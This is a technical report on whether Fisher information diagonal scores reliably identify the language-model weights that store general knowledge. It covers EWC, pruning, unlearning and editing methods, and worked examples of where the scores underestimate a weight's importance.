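# Whether the Fisher information diagonal identifies the parameters that matter for general knowledge in large language models

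## What the Fisher diagonal is and how it came to stand for importance

The Fisher information matrix, a standard object in statistics, describes how strongly a probabilistic model's predictions depend on its parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights. The diagonal of the matrix contains one non-negative number for each parameter. Machine learning researchers often use this number to measure importance. They compute it for every weight in a network, rank the weights, and treat those near the top as the ones that matter.

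Continual learning and machine unlearning both depend on that reading. Continual learning trains a network on one task after another and uses the ranking to choose which weights to protect. Machine unlearning alters a trained model to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest, and it uses the ranking to choose which weights to change. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. A mask is a list that marks whether the procedure may change each parameter.

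A developer who wants to remove what a language model knows about one private individual might score every weight on ordinary text, freeze the high scorers, and let unlearning change only the others. This works only if the high-scoring weights hold the general knowledge worth keeping and the facts about the individual can be removed without changing those weights. If the second condition fails, the model may pass every test of general ability and answer no questions about the individual, yet still contain the facts. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they train the model briefly and see whether the removed knowledge comes back.

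*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry to a competition in language-model unlearning, scores weights by their squared gradients on the retain set. It then makes small updates to high-scoring weights and larger updates to low-scoring ones.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are by averaging, over a body of text, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

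Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. Attention, one of the two main components of a layer, moves information between positions. Its parameters are four matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs. Researchers who "freeze attention" hold these matrices fixed, as in the experiments of *What Should We Freeze?* (2026).

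The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a "down-projection" matrix to shrink the result and write it back into the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which computes two expansions in parallel and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one scales the other. Much earlier research, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) summarizes, assigns MLP layers a key role in storing facts, so methods that edit or remove facts often change only MLP weights.

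### The definition

Write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to next token $y$ after text $x$. Let $g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the gradient of the log probability. The Fisher matrix, as Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines it for models of this type, is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, g\, g^\top \right].$$

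The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the gradients for parameters $i$ and $j$. On the diagonal this becomes an average square:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The texts $x$ come from a real dataset, so a Fisher score depends on that dataset as well as on the model. The tokens $y$ come from the model's own predictions, which makes this version the true Fisher.

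Most practical work uses something else. The empirical Fisher takes the tokens that actually occur in the data:

$$\tilde F_{ii} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The empirical Fisher is convenient because ordinary training code already computes the gradients it needs. *FIRM* (2026), a recent unlearning method, uses it with the language-model loss. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher, because the observed tokens are not drawn from the model. The two approach each other only as the model's predictions approach the real distribution of the data, and they can differ badly elsewhere. Some statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for the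 version with real inputs and outputs drawn from the model, which this report calls the true Fisher.

### Why a squared gradient says anything about predictions

The case for the Fisher as a sensitivity measure rests on a short calculation. Suppose someone changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + d$, where $d$ is a small vector. The usual measure of how far the predictions have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average drop in log probability over tokens drawn from the original model:

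$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+d}(y)\right].$$

Expand the second term to second order, with $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_\theta(y)$:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[g]^\top d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H]\, d.$$

The linear term is zero. Since $g = \nabla p_\theta / p_\theta$, its average is $\sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y)$, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient vanishes. For the quadratic term, differentiating $g$ once more gives $H = \nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta - g g^\top$. The average of the first piece vanishes for the same reason as before, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[H] = -F$. Averaging over texts then gives

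$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d,$$

with an error that, as Martens notes, is of third order in $d$. Both cancellations need $y$ to come from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher has no such derivation behind it.

If only parameter $i$ moves, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12 F_{ii} d_i^2$. Doubling the step quadruples the shift in predictions, and a parameter with a hundred times the $F_{ii}$ causes a hundred times the shift for the same step. For small steps, the Fisher diagonal therefore measures exactly how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter moving alone. When many parameters move together, the formula also contains a term $F_{ij} d_i d_j$ for every pair. The diagonal omits these terms, which can increase the shift or cancel it.

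People drop the off-diagonal entries because storing the full matrix is impractical. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) notes that the memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

A transformer computes a number called a logit for each candidate token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show that a parameter's true Fisher score at one position equals the probability-weighted variance, across tokens, of its effect on the logits. In their example, a sentence begins "She drank a cup of," and "tea" and "coffee" are both likely to come next. A parameter that raises both logits equally doesn't change the relative odds of the two words, so its score is close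 to zero. If each word had probability one half, and a unit of change in another parameter raised the logit for "tea" by 2 and didn't change the logit for "coffee," the variance would be 1. The Fisher diagonal is therefore higher for parameters that affect the model's choice between tokens it already gives high probability.

### Pruning by second derivatives

Ranking weights by curvature, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their present values, began as a way to make networks smaller and was later used in continual learning. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete the weights whose removal would raise the training error least. Testing each deletion directly would have taken too long, so they predicted its effect with a Taylor expansion, as in the calculation above but applied to the error itself.

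They made three simplifications. Training has converged, so the gradient is zero; the error is close to quadratic; and the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate effects, so that only the diagonal second derivatives $h_{kk}$ count. Deleting a weight $u_k$ means taking the step $-u_k$, and the predicted rise in error, which they named the saliency, is

$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2.$$

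"Optimal Brain Damage" tested this on a network for reading handwritten digits with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion did too badly to plot on the same chart. The predicted error matched the actual error until about 800 weights, or roughly 30 percent, had been removed, after which the terms left out of the approximation began to matter. When the network was retrained after the deletions, performance stayed almost the same until about 60 percent of the weights were gone.

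Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole matrix of second derivatives instead. They reported that the matrix was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined, which led the earlier method to delete the wrong weights. They also remarked that measuring error by KL divergence turns this matrix into the Fisher matrix. More generally, averaging the second derivatives of the loss over the model's predicted outputs, rather than the observed ones, gives the Fisher matrix, so it approximates the curvature of the loss when the model fits its data well.

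### Elastic weight consolidation

The modern reading of the Fisher diagonal owes most to Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks that learn task A and then task B tend to lose A, because training on B overwrites the weights that A needs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac12\,\lambda \sum_k F_{kk}\,(\theta_k - a_k)^2.$$

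Here $a_k$ is the value of parameter $k$ after training on A, $F_{kk}$ is its Fisher score on A's data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters with higher scores.

The justification is Bayesian. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of the parameters given both datasets is the log probability of B's data given the parameters, plus the log probability of the parameters given A's data, minus a constant. All the information from A's data is therefore in the distribution $p(\theta \mid D_A)$. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so the method uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centered on the old values $a_k$, with the Fisher diagonal as the precision (one over the variance) for each parameter. The logarithm of a Gaussian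 is a quadratic, which gives the penalty. On this reading, a high score means that A's data constrains the parameter tightly, and a low score means that many other values would have worked nearly as well for A.

In the original tests, EWC let a network learn a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with its pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and penalizing changes to every weight equally left it too little freedom to learn the new ones. On sequences of ten Atari games, an agent given plain training never learned to play more than one game, while EWC let it play several, though not as well as ten separately trained networks.

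To find out why the method fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that went mostly into weights with low Fisher scores hurt performance less than noise spread evenly, which supports the ranking. They then confined the noise to weights that, according to the Fisher, should not affect the output at all. The agent's game score still fell about as much as it had when the noise went mostly into low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters are unimportant. The second result is more relevant to anyone who plans to rewrite a model's low-scoring weights.

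EWC became a standard method anyway, and its interpretation of the Fisher diagonal as a measure of importance spread with it. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, calls the diagonal a sensible proxy for importance because it measures how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) lists other uses of the diagonal, including compressing models and choosing which weights to fine-tune.

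### Adoption in unlearning and editing

Unlearning research adopted the same score to guide the removal of information. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed information from image classifiers by adding noise to the weights, and used the Fisher on the retained data to shape the noise so that it would spare what the network still needed. They explicitly linked this method to both EWC and Optimal Brain Damage. They also held that changing the network's answers is not enough, and that someone who can inspect the weights should be unable to recover information about the forgotten data.

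Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, made the procedure selective. They compute one Fisher score for each weight on the forget set and another on the full training data. When the ratio of the first score to the second exceeds a chosen threshold, they shrink the weight, and they shrink it more when the ratio is larger. The method relies on the hypothesis that networks keep "specialized" information, such as what one person looks like, in different weights from "generalized" information, such as how to recognize that a picture contains a person. They tested the method on image classifiers and found it competitive with methods that retrain the network. Good accuracy on the two sets of images does not establish that the two kinds of information are stored in different weights.

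Versions for language models followed. *FILA*, from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), uses Fisher scores to set the starting values of LoRA adapters, small added matrices trained in place of the full weights. According to *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), FILA's scores are ratios of forget-set to retain-set Fisher values, and its successor, VILA, corrects them because the average gradient on real data is not zero. *MMUnlearner* (2025), for models that handle both images and text, applies a hard threshold to a similar ratio to get a mask.

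Knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, now also uses the score. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compute the empirical Fisher diagonal for MLP down-projection matrices from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then penalize changes to each weight in proportion to its score, which leaves low-scoring weights free to take up new facts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method averages 88.8 on the CounterFact editing benchmark, against 87.7 for AlphaEdit, the strongest competing method. They also show that AlphaEdit performs about the same with its main mechanism switched off, which leaves little more than a uniform penalty on all weights. So using each weight's score, rather than just keeping the edits small, appears to add about one point.

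*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) states the common reading most plainly, claiming that directions with high Fisher values "carry the capability the pretrained checkpoint encodes" and that low-scoring coordinates have room for new information. The argument is a little loose because it switches from directions to coordinates. A direction can mix millions of weights, while a coordinate is a single weight, and the KL formula does not imply that the rankings of directions and coordinates agree.

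### Four meanings of "this parameter matters"

These methods use one number to support at least four different claims about a weight. Testing each claim requires a different kind of experiment, which a later section covers.

The most modest claim is sensitivity, meaning that a small change to the weight changes the outputs. The KL formula directly supports this for one weight at a time and for the kind of text used to compute the score.

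The predicted damage from deleting a weight depends on its Fisher score and also on its size, which Optimal Brain Damage took into account too. Suppose one weight has a Fisher score of 100 and a value of 0.01, and another has a score of 1 and a value of 1. The formula $\tfrac12 F_{ii}\theta_i^2$ predicts damage of 0.005 from deleting the first and 0.5 from deleting the second, which is a hundred times as much despite the lower score. Deletion is also often too large a change for the formula to hold.

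Whether further training must leave a weight alone is a separate question, because the answer depends on where that training would push the weight and whether other weights could make up for the change. High Fisher scores are an awkward guide here because they also mark the weights that learn. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and updated only the top 0.1 percent of weights by Fisher score, they got 85 percent of the improvement that came from training every weight. Freezing those weights might therefore preserve old abilities partly by preventing the model from learning new ones.

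Unlearning depends most on the claim that a weight stores a particular piece of information, and sensitivity is weak evidence for that claim. A scale factor that multiplies the whole residual stream affects every prediction but contains no fact about anyone. A weight that acts only when the text mentions one obscure town has a gradient near zero on almost all ordinary text, so its average score is tiny, even if the model cannot name the town's river without it.

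*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), which studies models trained jointly by many parties who keep their data private, proposes that memorized information tends to sit in "redundant" parameters, the ones that score low on the remaining data. If so, the developer's mask would leave the right weights open to change, but low-scoring weights would not be free space for new facts, because they would already hold old ones.

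## What squared gradients measure, and when they miss what a weight does

Anyone who plans to change a weight wants to know how much the loss will rise. For a small change $d$ to the parameters, the loss $L$ on a body of text changes by about

$$L(\theta+d)-L(\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla L^\top d+\tfrac12\, d^\top H_L\, d,$$

where $H_L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Several things have to be true before an average squared gradient can stand in for the right-hand side. The linear term has to vanish, which happens only if training has brought the model to a minimum of the loss on that text. The quadratic formula has to hold over the whole distance the weight will move. The Fisher matrix has to approximate the Hessian, and the tokens in the data have to be an adequate substitute for tokens drawn from the model. The text also has to represent the knowledge that someone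 wants to keep or remove.

Using the true Fisher only to predict how far the model's outputs will shift requires fewer assumptions, because the KL formula holds for small weight changes whether or not training has finished.

Papers on language models often replace labels drawn from the model's predictions with the correct labels, and justify this in a line or two. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, replaces the model's predicted distribution with one that puts all the probability on the correct label, on the grounds that this label matters most for the loss. *Less is MoE* (2026), on pruning, argues instead that changing a weight by $\delta$ changes the loss on one example by roughly the gradient times $\delta$, so the average squared gradient measures the typical size of that change.

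Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, turns this second idea into a derivation. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss on every old example where it was. To first order, a change $d$ moves the loss on example $n$ by $g_n^\top d$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of that example's loss. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives

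$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(g_n^\top d)^2=d^\top \tilde F\, d,$$

with the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ in the middle. This holds at any point in training and makes no claim about curvature. It is probably the safest account of what squared gradients measure, which is how strongly the losses on individual examples respond to a very small change. Whether the response carries over to larger changes is a separate matter, and for an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly, the first-order response is close to zero whatever happens further away.

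### When the Fisher tracks curvature

Most users of the score want it to reflect curvature, and Kunstner, Balles and Hennig examined whether it does. Their argument starts by splitting the loss into two stages. The network computes logits from the parameters, and a loss function turns the logits into a single number. Applying the chain rule twice gives

$$H_L=\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top A_n J_n+\frac1N\sum_{n,m} r_{nm}\,\nabla^2 f_{nm}.$$

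Here $f_{nm}$ is logit $m$ on example $n$, and $r_{nm}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and $A_n$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The first sum is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the curvature the loss would have if the logits were linear in the parameters.

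For a model that converts logits into probabilities with a softmax, $A_n$ depends on the predicted probabilities and not on which token actually came next. Averaging over tokens drawn from the model therefore leaves $A_n$ unchanged, so the true Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The residual $r_{nm}$ is the predicted probability of token $m$, minus 1 if that token is the correct one. As the model fits its data better, $r_{nm}$ moves toward zero, the second sum shrinks, and the true Fisher gets closer to the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the gap.

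Defenders of the empirical Fisher have noted that it also fits the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if the split comes later, so that the first stage outputs the probability $b$ of the correct answer and the second computes $-\log b$. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but object to this split because the derivative of $-\log b$ is $-1/b$, which is never zero for a probability. The leftover term therefore need not disappear as the fit improves. They propose tightening the definition to rule out such splits.

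Martens gives a small example in which the empirical Fisher differs from the true Fisher. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts a number using a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The only data point is 0, so the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ plus a constant. The curvature of the loss and the true Fisher are both 1 everywhere. The empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which equals 100 at $\theta=10$ and falls to zero at the minimum, where training ends and people usually compute importance scores.

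Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher near a minimum only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the process that generated the data, and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find that setting. The common argument that the two agree once the model fits the data well leaves out these conditions. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to 1,000 points from two classes. The two matrices matched at the minimum when both classes had the same spread, as the model implicitly assumes. When the spreads differed, the matrices disagreed, and more data would not have fixed it. The mismatched models classified at least 85 percent of points correctly, against 73 percent for the well-matched one, so good accuracy doesn't show that the first condition holds.

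A large neural network is flexible enough to meet the first condition but often fails the second. When it fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient for each training example approaches zero, so the empirical Fisher does too, but the curvature generally does not.

Language models probably fall in between. Ordinary text is never fully predictable, so gradients on typical text remain well above zero even late in training. Memorized passages and heavily repeated fine-tuning examples are closer to the perfectly fitted case. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher needed about 500 samples to come close to the true one. Even the true Fisher could approximate the Hessian poorly, because the data were noisy and the model didn't match them. Pretrained models may also fail the condition that the model is at a minimum,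 since the gradient on a chosen retain set need not average to zero. Unlearning researchers have raised the same objection.

### Why the empirical version often works anyway

Kunstner and colleagues accept that methods using the empirical Fisher have done well in practice, but they dispute that this is because it captures curvature. Training estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which makes the estimate noisy. Up to a scale factor, the empirical Fisher equals the covariance of that noise plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself. An optimizer that divides its steps by this quantity takes smaller steps in directions where the gradient varies more between examples, which can help even if the quantity doesn't reflect curvature. They suggest that the name "empirical Fisher" may be a historical mistake and that "non-central second moment" of the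 gradient would be more accurate.

This explanation justifies using squared gradients in optimizers better than it justifies using them as importance scores. If half the examples push a weight up and half push it down, the weight gets a high score. It makes sense for an optimizer to take smaller steps on that weight, but the disagreement alone doesn't show that the weight holds knowledge worth protecting.

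The true Fisher is not much harder to estimate than the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one output from the model for each input and squaring the gradient for that output gives an unbiased estimate and takes about as much computation. Using the model's most likely output instead gives a biased estimate, and with a squared-error loss the gradient is always zero. Researchers have been slow to change their practice. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) acknowledges the warning about the empirical Fisher but still uses it because it is practical.

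There is also direct evidence that the empirical score carries useful information about weights. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested the score in six settings, including merging eight fine-tuned T5 language models, pruning an image classifier, and choosing which half of a BERT model's fine-tuned weights to keep. The score did better than a simple method without Fisher scores in all six. They also found that a much cruder substitute, the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps during training, worked about as well as the score.

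The comparison methods were easy to beat, however. Merging was compared with a plain average of the models, and pruning with deleting weights at random. The rough substitute performed equally well, which suggests that these tasks need only a coarse ranking. A ranking can be much better than chance and still be wrong about the particular weights behind one fact, which unlearning needs to identify.

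### Five ways to compute the score

EWC is a cleaner test of how much it matters which way the Fisher diagonal is calculated. van de Ven found several methods in published EWC code and compared five of them. The exact method computes a squared gradient for every possible label of each training example and weights it by the model's probability for that label. The second does the same for 500 randomly chosen examples. The third samples one label per example from the model. The fourth, the empirical Fisher, uses each example's true label. The fifth also uses true labels, but it sums the gradients over a batch of 128 examples before squaring.

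The tests used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each split into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives average percent accuracy across all five tasks at the end of training. Each figure is a mean over 30 random seeds at the best penalty strength for that version.

| Calculation | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.1 | 84.9 |
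| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9 | 84.6 |
| One label drawn from the model | 99.1 | 83.8 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| Empirical, squared by batch | 99.1 | 83.4 |
| No penalty | 85.4 | 69.5 |

On Split MNIST the choice made no real difference. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, which van de Ven describes as significant. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak, though. The standard errors of the two means are 0.65 and 0.77 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error if the runs are independent. The 14-point gain over no penalty is clear, but it doesn't show that the ranking of weights is right, because the comparison did not include a penalty that treats every weight equally.

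The versions differed much more in the penalty strength they needed. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A researcher who copies the penalty strength from one paper and the Fisher code from another could get a penalty that does almost nothing, or one that prevents learning, and might wrongly blame EWC. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used Adam's running average in EWC on a harder image benchmark. Accuracy was 75.3 percent with rescaled scores and 61.5 percent without rescaling.

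### Squaring a batch instead of an example

The batched version exists largely for convenience. PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, normally returns one combined gradient for a batch, so it is easiest to square that. Van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most widely used version in the field.

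Squaring after adding is a different operation from adding after squaring. For two examples with gradients $a$ and $b$,

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2+2ab.$$

If two examples in a batch have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ for the same weight, the sum of squares is 2 but the square of the sum is 0. The squared sum therefore gives the weight a score of zero even though it matters to both examples. If both gradients are $+1$, the sum of squares is still 2, but the square of the sum is 4. Squaring the summed gradient thus gives higher scores to weights whose gradients have the same sign across the batch.

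When the labels come from the model, each example's gradient has an average of zero, so the cross terms cancel on average and, as Li and colleagues explain, batching introduces no bias. The cross terms may not cancel if the labels come from the data. Batching also shrinks the estimates in most training code, which averages the loss over the batch. The square of an average of 128 unrelated gradients is about 128 times smaller than the average of their squares, which would explain much of the extra penalty strength the batched version needs.

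In a language model, gradients can cancel or reinforce one another before they are squared even when the batch contains a single text, because each token contributes its own gradient. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026), for example, computes one gradient for each whole response and squares that. The paper does acknowledge that its score equals neither the true Fisher nor the Hessian.

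van de Ven's networks were small image classifiers, one with two hidden layers of 400 units and the other a reduced version of a standard design called ResNet-18. His recommendation to compute the score exactly, on fewer examples if necessary, doesn't transfer easily. An exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible label, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at each position. Drawing one token from the model is the realistic alternative.

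Wiest compared two versions of the Fisher penalty on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, by training small added matrices on three tasks in sequence. The version with sampled tokens averaged 57.6 percent and the empirical version 57.0, a difference well within the noise. Training with no penalty also averaged 57.0. Because the penalty barely helped, the experiment had little chance of showing which version of the Fisher is better.

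### A fact the model is sure of

A Fisher score can badly underestimate what a weight does, even when the score is computed exactly. Suppose a single weight $w$, whose input is always 1, sets the logit for a yes-or-no question. The model answers correctly with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training has raised $p$ to 0.999, so $w=\ln 999\approx 6.907$.

The derivative of the log probability of the correct answer is $1-p=0.001$. The data always contain the correct answer, so the empirical Fisher is $0.001^2=0.000001$. The true Fisher also counts the wrong answer, which the model would give one time in a thousand and for which the squared derivative is $0.999^2$. The weighted average is

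$$0.999\times0.001^2+0.001\times0.999^2=0.000999.$$

Nearly all of the true Fisher score comes from the answer that never appears in the data. The empirical score uses only answers that do appear, so it is about a thousand times smaller.

Deleting the weight ($w=0$) leaves the model guessing, so the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.693, an increase of about 0.692. The pruning formula, $\tfrac12 F w^2$, predicts an increase of 0.024 with the true Fisher and 0.000024 with the empirical Fisher. These estimates are too small by factors of 29 and 29,000, respectively. Including the linear term, which the formula omits, adds only 0.007 to the predicted increase.

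Here the true Fisher exactly equals the second derivative of the loss. The error arises because the quadratic formula assumes that this curvature stays constant, when it rises from about 0.001 at the starting point to 0.25 at $w=0$.

This affects how weights rank against each other. Suppose another weight plays the same role for a second fact, which the model recalls less reliably, answering the question correctly with probability 0.9.

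| | Fact known at 0.9 | Fact known at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.197 | 6.907 |
| True Fisher | 0.09 | 0.000999 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Predicted rise in loss, true Fisher | 0.217 | 0.024 |
| Predicted rise in loss, empirical Fisher | 0.024 | 0.000024 |
| Actual rise in loss on deletion | 0.588 | 0.692 |

Deleting the weight behind the better-known fact does more damage than deleting the weight behind the lesser-known one, yet it scores 90 times lower on the true Fisher and 10,000 times lower on the empirical Fisher. Multiplying each score by the squared weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does, narrows the gap but still ranks the two weights in the wrong order. A mask that protects high-scoring weights would therefore leave the better-known fact unprotected.

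The low score still correctly predicts the effect of small changes. If $w$ were halved, the model would still give the right answer with probability 0.97. A well-learned fact has a margin of safety, which further training may never use up if it moves every weight only slightly. But Fisher-based methods such as EWC let low-scoring weights move furthest, which could use up that margin. Martens describes the corresponding problem in optimization, where very small Fisher values lead to very large steps and the quadratic approximation breaks down over long distances. This may partly explain why Kirkpatrick and colleagues found EWC overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

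Scores also vanish in real networks. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) analyzed the last layer of image classifiers, where a weight's score contains the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. When the network is confident and correct, that difference is close to zero for every class. When they averaged the scores over all CIFAR-100 training images of one class, the map of the layer's scores was nearly blank, even in the column for the correct class.

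Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit while computing the scores, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. In the example above, this would raise the 0.999 weight's empirical score from 0.000001 to 0.998 and the 0.9 weight's to 0.81, which puts them in the right order. The result is no longer strictly a Fisher score. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten steps, final accuracy rose from 5.8 percent with ordinary EWC to 58.9 percent with the change.

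Some of that improvement may reflect a weak version of ordinary EWC, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batch shortcut. When Wiest tested the remedy elsewhere, it greatly improved labeling the parts of images, made no difference on a sequence of language tasks, and did slightly worse than ordinary EWC on another image benchmark.

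Uniformly low scores are a smaller problem than scores that are low for the wrong weights. Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, found that scores computed after training had converged were so close to zero that the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the main loss, so they computed the scores early in training instead. A stronger penalty would also have compensated for uniformly small scores, but it would not correct the order of the two weights in the table.

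### Tokens the model predicts badly

Confident correct predictions contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher, so the rest must come from other predictions. In the earlier example, the model gives one answer with probability 0.999. If the data contain the other answer, the squared derivative is $0.999^2$, or about 0.998, which is about as much as a million correct predictions at that confidence contribute. The true Fisher for that question is 0.000999 whichever answer the data contain, because it depends on the model's predicted probabilities.

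Wiest measured the effect by training a very small network on 512 points in two classes, with 5 percent of the points deliberately mislabeled. The mislabeled points accounted for 78 percent of the sum of the empirical Fisher diagonal. Wiest then divided each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output, a correction that *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) introduced for optimization. This reduced the mislabeled points' contribution to about 5 percent, in line with their share of the data.

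In ordinary text, surprising tokens include misspellings, serial numbers and unfamiliar names, as well as facts the model hasn't learned. A retain set full of such tokens would direct protection toward the weights that training on them would change most. This also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of the learning in further training happens in high-scoring weights, although they defined the score differently.

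It isn't clear how much the imbalance hurts in practice. In a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-100, Wiest found that the contributions of individual examples varied by more than a factor of a thousand, even with the top and bottom 5 percent excluded. But correcting for this raised accuracy on an image benchmark only from 64.2 to 66.2 percent. It made no detectable difference to Qwen2.5-3B on the language tasks, where the penalty itself had little effect.

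### A fact that rarely comes up

Correcting how much each token counts doesn't help with a fact that the text rarely mentions. If a weight affects the model's predictions for only one token in a million, and its squared gradient on that token is 1, its average score is 0.000001. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.01 on every token, perhaps one that slightly adjusts how often the model uses common words, has an average score of 0.01. That is 10,000 times higher, although the first weight has 100 times the squared gradient on the one token where it acts.

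Both numbers are accurate averages over typical text, but measuring a weight's importance to one fact requires a different average. Wiest makes the general point that a single average can hide sensitivity confined to some inputs. Measuring the average loss after deleting the first weight wouldn't reveal the damage either. If the deletion raised the loss on the one token it affects by 5, enough to cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 150, the average loss would rise by 0.000005.

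Small samples make the problem worse. Li and colleagues say a Fisher calculation usually takes a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A token that occurs once in a million has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and if it doesn't appear, the weight that depends on it scores exactly zero. If the token appears once, the weight scores 0.00001, which is ten times its long-run average but still a thousandth of the score of the weight with a small effect everywhere.

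Confidence lowers the score of a rare fact's weight further. If the model assigns the fact a probability of 0.999, and the weight behind it works like the one in the yes-or-no example, the weight's average score is about $10^{-9}$ on the true Fisher and $10^{-12}$ on the empirical Fisher. These are invented weights, each acting alone, and a real model may store a fact across many weights that also do other work. The arithmetic shows only that we should expect a score near zero on ordinary text both from a weight that does nothing and from a weight that holds a rare, well-learned fact. A later section covers measurements of whether rare facts actually lie where average curvature is low.

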